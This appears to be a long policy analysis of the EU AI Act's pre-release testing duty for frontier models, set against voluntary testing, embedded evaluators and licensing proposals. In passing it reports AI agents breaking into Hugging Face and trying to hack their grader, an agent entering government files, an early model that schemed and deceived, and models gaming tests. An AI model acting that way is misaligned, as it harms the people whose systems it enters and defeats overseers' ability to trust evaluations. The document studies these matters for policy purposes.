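The calculation leaves out how much money AI saves. It treats a firm's entire operating expenses as savings, although the same survey found that AI typically cut costs by 8.9%. With that figure included, the loss for a year is:

$312,000 × 0.089 ≈ $28,000

If the 8.9% applies to operating expenses, the association's full range falls from $109,000–$375,000 to roughly $38,000–$90,000. That is still a lot of money for a small firm, but the survey can't show how much of it Article 55 causes. The association also blames privacy and competition law, and its sample includes British firms, although Britain has no such duty. One member's examples of late releases were Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, both features of Apple's products.

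The survey's timing is also a problem, because *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) covered it in October 2025, only two months after the duty began to apply to new models. Nearly 60% of the European firms said regulation had delayed their products, but so did 44% of the American ones. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026), an article about model evaluations, later cited the losses, which misleads readers about what the association measured.

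The claim that the duty itself keeps new models from Europeans needs better evidence. *Uudet tekoälymallit joutuvat EU:ssa syyniin ennen julkaisua*, from the Finnish site Dawn.fi, warns that strict evaluation could delay new models, but it gives no figures and wrongly assumes that they must pass an EU inspection. A useful study would compare when the same frontier models reached the EU and the US, then separate the effect of testing from other possible causes of delay.

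Even a proven gap would need careful interpretation. Heron's developer has to run most of its tests only once, wherever its customers live. If it launched Heron in the US before finishing the tests, Europeans would get the model later than Americans, but the law would also have protected them from a model that had not been fully tested. The developer might also keep Heron out of Europe because it feared a dispute over its paperwork. Europeans would then lose access to the model without any gain in safety, and Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is a reason to look for losses of this kind.

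### The burden on smaller developers

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small budget. In the Future Society's table, the share is about nineteen times as large for a model trained with 10^24 operations as for one trained with 10^26. A large company can also assign its lawyers and security staff to the work, while a start-up may have to take engineers off its only product.

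The usual reply is that Article 55 covers very few companies, and that start-ups rarely train a model with more than 10^25 operations. That reply was stronger in 2023, when the Future Society counted two models above that level. By October 2026, the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, Arab48 reports, though a request for information does not prove that Article 55 applies to the recipient.

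The fixed threshold will also apply to more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and contesting it takes time and legal advice. This objection justifies raising the threshold regularly. It would justify abolishing the duty only if the Commission refused to raise the threshold and the duty came to affect many small companies.

Small firms that only build products on someone else's model don't have to do the tests in Article 55, and they may benefit from them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), which reports on a meeting at Columbia University about openness and safety, found that a lack of standard safety tools raises costs particularly for developers who build on open models, because most closed models already come with some filters. If the original developer evaluated its model thoroughly, these firms would know which safeguards they need to add.

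The Digital SME Alliance has also criticised the EU for doing too little. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the alliance complained that Europe's response "has been silence", according to Soares. Small firms can want both simpler rules for themselves and firm supervision of the few companies whose models they depend on.

### What the duty does to open-weight models

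In July 2026, more than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Mills reports that they argued restricting open-weight models would concentrate AI in a few companies that keep their models closed. They also presented openness as a form of safety, because users can inspect and adapt a model themselves instead of having to trust its developer.

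A duty to test can work like a restriction on publishing weights, because the same test result can stop an open release and allow a closed one. Suppose two companies find that their models can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The company with a closed model can put a filter on its servers, test the filter and release the model. The company that wants to publish its weights can't rely on a filter. It has to remove the ability from the model in a way that retraining won't easily reverse, or keep the weights to itself.

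Opponents can fairly call this unequal, but the risks also differ. Releasing a model's weights openly lets researchers find flaws, but it can't replace testing before release because criminals get the weights on the same day.

The open-weight developers' argument is stronger when the danger is uncertain. A cautious developer would add a large safety margin to its test results because it can't correct a mistake after release, so some harmless models would stay private. Universities and small companies would lose the chance to study or adapt them, and the remaining closed providers could charge more. Estimates of the duty's benefits should subtract these losses, even though they are hard to measure because nobody can count the uses of a model that was never released.

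This is a reason to set the threshold carefully, but not to let developers release models without testing them. Microsoft signed both the open letter and the Code, so it evidently considers defending open weights compatible with accepting safety tests.

### Writing a young science into law

Jones reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose ideas on competitiveness the European executives cited, said in September 2025 that the EU should pause the Act until people had assessed the risks of AI further. But assessing the risks of a new model requires testing it. A pause would make sense if companies would produce the same evidence without a legal duty, or if the duty would make that evidence worse.

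A legal duty to test could make the evidence worse by fixing methods too early. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that regulating the future is difficult, yet rules must be specific to mean anything. The paper welcomes the Act and the Code as a promising step, though a sceptic could conclude from the same observation that legislators should wait.

The EU left the details to the Code for this reason, but that flexibility adds to the uncertainty that Meta complains about. Critics who want certainty and critics who want flexibility are asking for opposite changes. Only having no duty would satisfy both, and each company would then decide whether to test.

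Harmonised standards, once they exist, may be more likely than the Act itself to keep outdated tests in use. If testers find a better way to detect sandbagging after a standard is published, a company's lawyers may still prefer the older method, because following the standard gives the company a presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies would need to revise their standards often, and their record on the standards for high-risk AI systems is not encouraging.

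*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues, more radically, that human experts can never check AI systems fast enough, however much companies spend, because the systems are too numerous and change too quickly. It therefore calls for automated methods of compliance. This is a serious worry for laws that cover thousands of products, but it matters less for a duty that applies to a few dozen models. It will matter more if companies start to update those models every week.

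### Testing to satisfy the rule

A company that tests only because the law requires it may stop as soon as it has enough for its report, whereas one that wants to know the answer will follow up a strange result. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy*, this can happen because high costs tempt companies to avoid as much of the Act as they can, while the threat of fines makes them comply with its literal terms. The paper calls the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision".

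Heron's developer has several ways to do this. It could stop training just short of 10^25 operations and improve the model by other means. It could choose tests on which Heron is likely to look harmless. Or it could avoid investigating a suspicion that Heron can disable a power station, because a written finding would oblige it to act. The last option is the most troubling, because the law would then reduce what the company knows.

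Companies are also tempted to test shallowly when no law requires testing. A company that finds a danger in its own model may face lawsuits, bad publicity and a delayed launch, whether or not it had to look. Article 55 adds the fear of a fine for what the company finds, but it also penalises not looking. Which effect is larger depends on whether officials can recognise a shallow test. A taxonomy of possible tricks doesn't show how often companies use them.

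The Future Society noted in 2023 that several of the requirements whose costs it estimated matched what AI companies already did. This limits both sides' claims, because requiring tests that a developer would have run anyway adds little cost and little public benefit. The public gains when the duty applies to companies that would otherwise have tested less or stopped testing under pressure from a rival.

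### Trade secrets

Testers may see an unreleased model, its weaknesses and the company's method of correcting them, all of which a competitor would pay to learn. The company can seek damages under a contract if a tester leaks this information, but a rival that has read it will still know it. If someone steals the weights, the company loses much of what it spent on training.

Developers and testers have begun to look for technical ways to keep their material confidential during testing. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute launched what DeepMind called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a frontier model, Mills reports. DeepMind encrypted the weights, the testers encrypted their questions, and the model answered inside a sealed part of a computer, so neither side saw what the other had supplied. The two sides had agreed in advance which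 results would be released from it.

This also stops a developer from training its model on the test questions. But the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, and it is not yet clear whether the method works for an agent that uses many tools over several hours. The method also can't protect what a signatory tells officials in its Model Report, so the company has to rely on the officials' duty of confidentiality. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit who receives sensitive material and to protect it well. A company that already gives government testers its unreleased models would find it hard to argue that no safe arrangement is possible.

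### What voluntary testing does better

The most constructive opponents of a legal duty want companies to keep testing, but they think testing works better when companies and governments do it by agreement.

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary testing to demonstrate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce the duty for general-purpose models until August 2026. American officials signed their first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A company and a government institute can also change a test as soon as a new danger appears, without checking whether the change fits a code or a standard.

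Another advantage is candour. Suppose a tester notices Heron doing something odd in a test that may be faulty. If the tester works for an institute with no power to fine anyone, Heron's engineers can send over their half-finished notes and ask for help. If the notes could become evidence in an investigation, the company's lawyers will want to read them first, so the conversation will be slower and the engineers will say less. This argument is plausible, but candour is hard to measure because outsiders can't compare what a company told them with what it kept to itself.

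A legal duty to test can coexist with voluntary agreements, and companies that signed the EU's Code still send models to the British and American institutes. But the two may become hard to separate. A company may be more guarded with the British institute if it expects the findings to reach the Commission through the company's Model Report. Legislators could reduce this problem by barring the use of early, informal findings in penalty cases, while still requiring companies to report the final results.

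Governments also know things that private testers don't. To find out whether Heron could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which information is both secret and useful. National governments hold most of these secrets and can't share them with every evaluation firm, but the American and British institutes can draw on colleagues with security clearance. But this advantage depends on who does the testing, so the US could compel developers to let its own experts test their models without putting the secrets at greater risk. The EU is in a weaker position, because the Commission can order an evaluation of an American model but can't order the American government to explain what to look for.

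## The case for going further: independent testers and official approval

Other critics think the EU's duty is too weak, because the company that profits from a release still makes the main decisions. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example. Martino Lena notes that, according to OpenAI's own safety document, monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. That decision may have been sensible, but OpenAI did not need approval from anyone outside the company to make it.

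Some of these critics would let the company decide whether to release a model, as long as someone else tests it. Others would let officials stop a model, in some cases before training begins.

### Outside testers by law

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation is one of the milder ideas. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents to the government quickly. Parliament had not passed the legislation by 11 November, and the government had not specified which test methods would be acceptable. Australian officials cite an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. The incident is better evidence for prompt reporting than for testing, since an independent evaluation might not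 have predicted it.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had mostly supported transparency laws until then, but his company's experience with Claude Mythos convinced him that they were no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

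Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects small companies, but it would also exempt a university that trained Heron on a public supercomputer and published the weights. The model would be just as dangerous, and the EU's threshold would cover it.

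In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added the idea of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. An ordinary outside tester has Heron for a few weeks and can judge only the model's behavior in that time. An embedded evaluator could also notice that the developer had dropped a biology test after a worrying early result, or that its engineers were ignoring a monitoring alarm.

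Anthropic adopted the idea voluntarily, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

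### Intervening before release

A rule that applies only at release comes too late for some dangers. Amodei cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which also tried to hack the program grading them. The attack happened during an evaluation, so even a strict approval scheme for new products would not have prevented it.

In an informal discussion paper in October 2026, Hungary's government proposed earlier intervention through a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to the Hungarian news site 444, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said these experts could assess the risks while a company is still developing and testing a model and, if necessary, slow or halt development.

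The evaluators would have security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. That could help with the EU's lack of access to weapons secrets. France, for example, has nuclear expertise that it could share with cleared officials but not with an ordinary evaluation firm. The paper also proposes a network of national contact points for when a company loses control of its model.

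Most frontier developers work in the United States, so the EU can't send a team into their offices without their consent. It could, however, make admission a condition of selling the model in Europe. A developer would then have to weigh European revenue against letting foreign officials interrupt its training runs.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. Under these principles, as Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or third parties licensed by the government would test and audit the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

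The most unusual principle is a waiting period. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. He wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. If Heron's developer finished training on 1 December 2026 and the period started then, it could not use Heron to improve the model's successor until 30 January 2027 under a 60-day wait, or 1 March under a 90-day wait.

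Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These steps make the proposal more credible, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require.

A waiting period has a practical advantage over approval, because officials need to check only when the company started using the model, not whether the model is safe. Even that would be hard to check from outside the company, since an engineer could ask Heron for advice on the next model without leaving any public trace. Enforcing the rule would probably require embedded evaluators.

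Belfield would eventually have regulators act even earlier, by approving each frontier training run before it starts. The company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear power station operators do. The safety case would describe the abilities the company expects the model to have, how it will protect the model from theft and how it plans to test it. A model's abilities may be unclear until after training, so at this stage regulators could judge the company's security and testing plans much better than the model itself.

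### Who can stop a model

Officials can hold back a model through a veto or a licence. Under a veto, the company may release the model unless officials object in time, whereas under a licence it has to wait until they agree. If the agency had not finished reviewing Heron by the planned release on 1 March, the model would go on sale under a veto but stay off the market under a licence.

Amodei's proposals are closer to a veto than to a licensing system. Under the November principles, an authority following clear procedures could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society or if the company's safeguards fell short of the standard for a model with those abilities. In June, however, he compared the system he wanted to American aviation rules, under which an aircraft must pass inspection before entering service. Taken literally, that comparison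 implies a licensing law.

Belfield's final stage, in which regulators authorise each release, is clearly a licence. To make companies comply, governments could restrict the newest AI chips to developers that accept oversight. A company might risk a fine to release Heron early, but it could not train a successor without the chips.

In May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a drug-style approval process for AI, but the White House did not adopt it. Mills reports that the executive order on AI explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers may instead submit a model to a body within NIST for a 30-day pre-release review that covers national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

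Amodei was already urging Trump in June to go further than the order and make tests compulsory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Congress may return to the question after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. But the White House could resist any bill, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

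| Approach | Who tests | When | Access | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | The company and, for signatories, usually outside evaluators it appoints | Mainly before release | Whatever is "appropriate" | The company; the Commission can step in |
| Australian bill | Independent evaluators | Not specified | Not specified | No blocking power reported |
| US executive order (in force) | A body within NIST | 30 days before release, if the company volunteers | Models the company submits | The company |
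| White House idea, May 2026 (not adopted) | Not decided | Before release | Not decided | The federal government |
| Hungary's FAST | Security-cleared EU experts | During development and testing | Inside the laboratory | The team |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | From the start of training | Close to an employee's for embedded evaluators | A government authority |
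| Belfield's design | Independent bodies such as government institutes | Before training and before release | Structured access, possibly including the weights | A regulator |

Some American politicians would go beyond all of these. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. No test result could make such a model legal, but officials would still need tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be banned.

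### Sharing the blame

Suppose an agency approves Heron and a gang then uses it to shut down a hospital. The developer will point out that government experts examined the model and allowed its release. The officials may also hesitate to withdraw it, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

The law can prevent the developer from using approval as a defence. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed every safety rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Courts could treat the approval as one piece of evidence and still ask whether the developer ignored something it knew. Keeping developers liable deals with compensation, but it would not stop the public from blaming the agency.

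The present EU system doesn't spare officials from blame either. If the AI Office received a worrying Model Report on release day and did nothing, people would want to know why after a disaster. Requiring approval would give officials more responsibility, but it would also give them a chance to act before anyone is hurt.

Fear of blame could affect officials' decisions more than the blame itself. An official who approves a dangerous model may have to explain it to parliament, while one who delays a useful model by six months will rarely hear from the people it would have helped. Officials would therefore tend to be too cautious. Legislators could counter this with deadlines and a duty to give reasons for each refusal. It would also help if the agency approved narrower claims, because officials could more easily defend "Our testers could not make Heron break into these networks" than "Heron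 is safe."

### Capture and delay

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the interests of the companies it regulates, or of someone else with power over it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised capture as an objection within hours of Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He also argued that regulation would let companies with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and keep newcomers out.

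Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address the second point, since they would exempt a start-up like Argil until it was large enough to afford the rules. But the established companies know the most about testing, so officials would depend on their advice when writing the tests. A test that suited Anthropic's methods could be needlessly difficult for a rival that builds models differently.

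The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fears the rules would be too easy to satisfy. He supports compulsory risk reports and audits, but doubts anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own safety policy alongside it. A regulator's power to block a model has little effect if the regulator never sees the evidence that would justify using it.

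Politicians can influence a regulator too. Mills cites an Associated Press story that staff at the American testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. (The centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Jordamøn recounts that in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. A government in such a dispute could be tempted to delay the company's next model on supposed safety grounds.

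This is the most serious objection to licensing, because a licence gives officials power over a company even when they do nothing. A veto is harder to abuse if the law makes officials identify a specific danger, publish as much of their reasoning as is safe and defend it in court. Those conditions would make political pressure easier to see, though they would not remove it.

Delay is partly a question of numbers. Belfield expected only five to ten companies to train frontier models, once or twice a year each, so there would be at most 20 models to review. If one team needed the Code's 20 business days for each model, and a year has about 250 business days, the agency would need:

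20 × 20 ÷ 250 = 1.6 teams

But companies now release models more often than that. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. That is a rate of about 40 a year. If ten companies kept it up, the agency would need:

400 × 20 ÷ 250 = 32 teams

Companies probably wouldn't keep up that pace all year, and models from the same family have a lot in common. The agency could fully review the strongest model and quickly compare the others with it. It would have to watch for small improvements that add up over several releases, a weakness already present in the Code's exemption for similar models. The agency could therefore avoid a bottleneck, but only if legislators fund it for the number of models companies release.

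### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work in a company's office see more than those who don't, but they also have more to lose by annoying the company. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Experts also worried about the reviewers' independence, since the companies choose them.

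METR's arrangement with Anthropic deals with some of this. Anthropic's criteria forbid evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

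Thezvi praises the original commitment but thinks companies are not giving the full employee-like access they promised, largely because they want to protect their intellectual property. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and calls the arrangement a pilot.

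Amodei cites banking as a precedent because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Krell disputes this comparison too, noting that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank supervisors also work for the state, so a bank can't end the arrangement, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

Legislators could fix much of this without moving evaluators out of the building. The regulator could assign them from an approved list, rotate them every year or two and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. An evaluator who upset Heron's developer would still have work. Hungary's plan goes further by using EU experts. But officials may hope for an industry job later, and they would need protection from political pressure as well as from the companies.

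### What the EU would have to amend

Some of these ideas fit within the current AI Act. The Commission could appoint FAST's members as its independent experts when it evaluates a model under Article 92. Companies can already admit embedded evaluators, and a revised Code could include a request that signatories do so. Martino Lena wants the next revision to include her taxonomy because, without it, extra evaluators would still be grading models against standards the companies had set.

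The EU would probably have to amend Article 55 to require outside testers for every frontier model, including those of companies that haven't signed the Code, because the recitals allow internal testing. Requiring official approval before release would also take an amendment, because the Commission can't add a licensing system through guidelines.

FAST's power to halt development would also be difficult to base on the present text. The powers in Article 93 to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled suit models that are already available, and Article 2(8) excludes much research and development before release. The Commission might argue that a request to reduce risk under Article 93 can cover an unfinished model, particularly if courts accept Pistillo's view that the Article 55 duties apply during development. But a company told to abandon a training run worth hundreds of millions of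 euros would almost certainly challenge the order. A compulsory waiting period before a company uses Heron to build its successor would have the same problem, so new legislation would be the safer basis for both.

### How EU governments have responded

Any amendment would need member states' support, and few of their leaders have publicly called for one. Before an EU summit on AI in Dublin in November 2026, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needed "an independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană. They also asked for an EU plan to respond to serious AI incidents. The Commission could pursue both largely through funding and coordination, without giving anyone a veto over releases.

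Sixteen governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating a national authority under the AI Act, according to the Armenian news site Mitk. Ten had made only a provisional choice, and six, including Hungary, had made none. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against them. The delay did not directly weaken the testing duty, since the AI Office supervises frontier models, but it did make Hungary a less convincing advocate of a new enforcement team.

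At the Dublin meeting, the leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. According to The Brussels Times, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the meeting afterwards, she talked mostly about business use of AI, new computing centres and the €500 billion or more she said Europe needed for "tech sovereignty".

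EU digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay appeared. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, Tanács said governments had to act if even the head of a frontier laboratory was publishing such an essay. He called for the EU to take a common position and promote an international agreement. He also told Hungarian reporters that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough.

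Other ministers were more cautious about new rules. France's Anne Le Hénanff wanted Europe to play an important part in creating a framework, and Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta called for a "global understanding" of the new risks. Germany's Karsten Wildberger said Europe should take the companies' calls for a slowdown seriously, but the decision was not Europe's to make while it was still trying to catch up. Poland's Dariusz Standerski said that "legislation is not the solution" and asked for more investment in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, for the Commission, also focused on cybersecurity and closer coordination between governments and industry. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

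## How testing has worked where it is voluntary

Companies have done some good testing voluntarily, but it has been patchy. By late 2025, some developers were giving outsiders weeks with a version of the model that had no safeguards, while others mentioned no outside testing at all. Companies that tested thoroughly in 2026 may have done so partly to satisfy European officials, so recent testing may not show what they would do voluntarily.

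### How a voluntary test runs

If Heron's developer wants both the American and the British institute to test its model, it first signs an agreement with each. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements allow joint research and testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The developer then supplies the model. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions and candidates for the final release. At least one tester had a helpful-only version or one that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. CAISI and UK AISI both examined the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and tested its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute compiled these details in November 2025 for its AI Safety Index, partly from companies' survey answers.

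Outside testers rarely get much time with a model before its release. No one outside OpenAI had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before it was released. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, about a week before Anthropic released the model. Both periods were shorter than the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example.

Companies have some control over what the public learns from voluntary testing. Testers who worked on GPT-5 before its release had signed confidentiality agreements, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also had the final say over which of their findings went into its system card, the safety document released with a model. After the release, testers could publish whatever they found in the public version. One of the testers, METR, published its full report.

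If UK AISI finds that Heron's cyber filter fails within an afternoon, the developer may fix the filter, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. Neither institute can stop the release, but each can warn its own government and, where the agreement allows, the public.

Private testers are in the same position. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. This is about as well as a voluntary system can work, but readers still had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked.

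### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within a week of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. The institute tested the model with two kinds of exercise.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

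Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck among the office computers, so the testers learned little about how it would handle the industrial systems.

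The AI Security Institute cautioned that the simulated networks had no staff defending them and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. The results might also understate Mythos's abilities, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit.

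A month later, the institute tested a newer version. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports. The rise from three successes to six on the first network could be partly luck. Between them, the two versions had nine successes in 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes over 20 attempts, and in 31,060 of them the newer version gets six or more:

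31,060 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.18

If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The three completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

Tests like these become more useful when the same institute repeats them across companies and over time. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. No single company could credibly produce such a series, because each has an interest in how its rivals look.

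Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, they argued that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Without outside tests, both sides would have had to rely mostly on the companies' own figures.

The Mythos tests are therefore good evidence that voluntary testing can be fast, skilled and public. They also show some of its gaps, since the institute's post doesn't state how long the testers had, what version Anthropic supplied or whether the company could ask for changes to the text. The post covers only cyberattacks and appeared after Anthropic's partners had received the model.

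### When the White House asked companies to wait

By September 2026, UK AISI was no longer assured of access to Anthropic's newest model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". De Zoete pointed out that his institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions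 within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model.

The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

UK AISI lost access to one of the world's most capable models, even though it is the best-funded body of its kind and no one claimed it had done poor work. The interruption seems to have been short, and the American government had an understandable reason for wanting to secure its own systems first, but UK AISI had no legal right to insist on access. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. That might not have settled the matter, because Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The EU has also had difficulty getting access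 to Mythos.

### What the US government has arranged

New agreements in May 2026 brought the number of developers in CAISI's scheme to five. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five as every major American frontier lab, but this overlooks Meta.

CAISI's position is insecure because no statute establishes it, and bills to do so have not passed. The administration pushed out one new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. The centre's main work has stayed much the same under two presidents, but a third could close it without asking Congress. NIST announced how many evaluations CAISI had completed, but not what any of them found.

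In June 2026 Trump added a second channel through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order covers only cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Mills describes the resulting review more broadly than the order's text does, as the work of a body within NIST that covers several kinds of weapon.

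The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the government may see it well before the public does. If Heron's developer planned to give the model to partners on 1 February 2027 and to everyone else on 1 March, government testers could start on 2 January. This is earlier than the EU's AI Office can expect a Model Report.

It is hard to judge how well the scheme works. According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. It still had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

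Some secrecy makes sense, since a public list of the hacking tasks would help attackers and any company that wanted to train its model for the test. But the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

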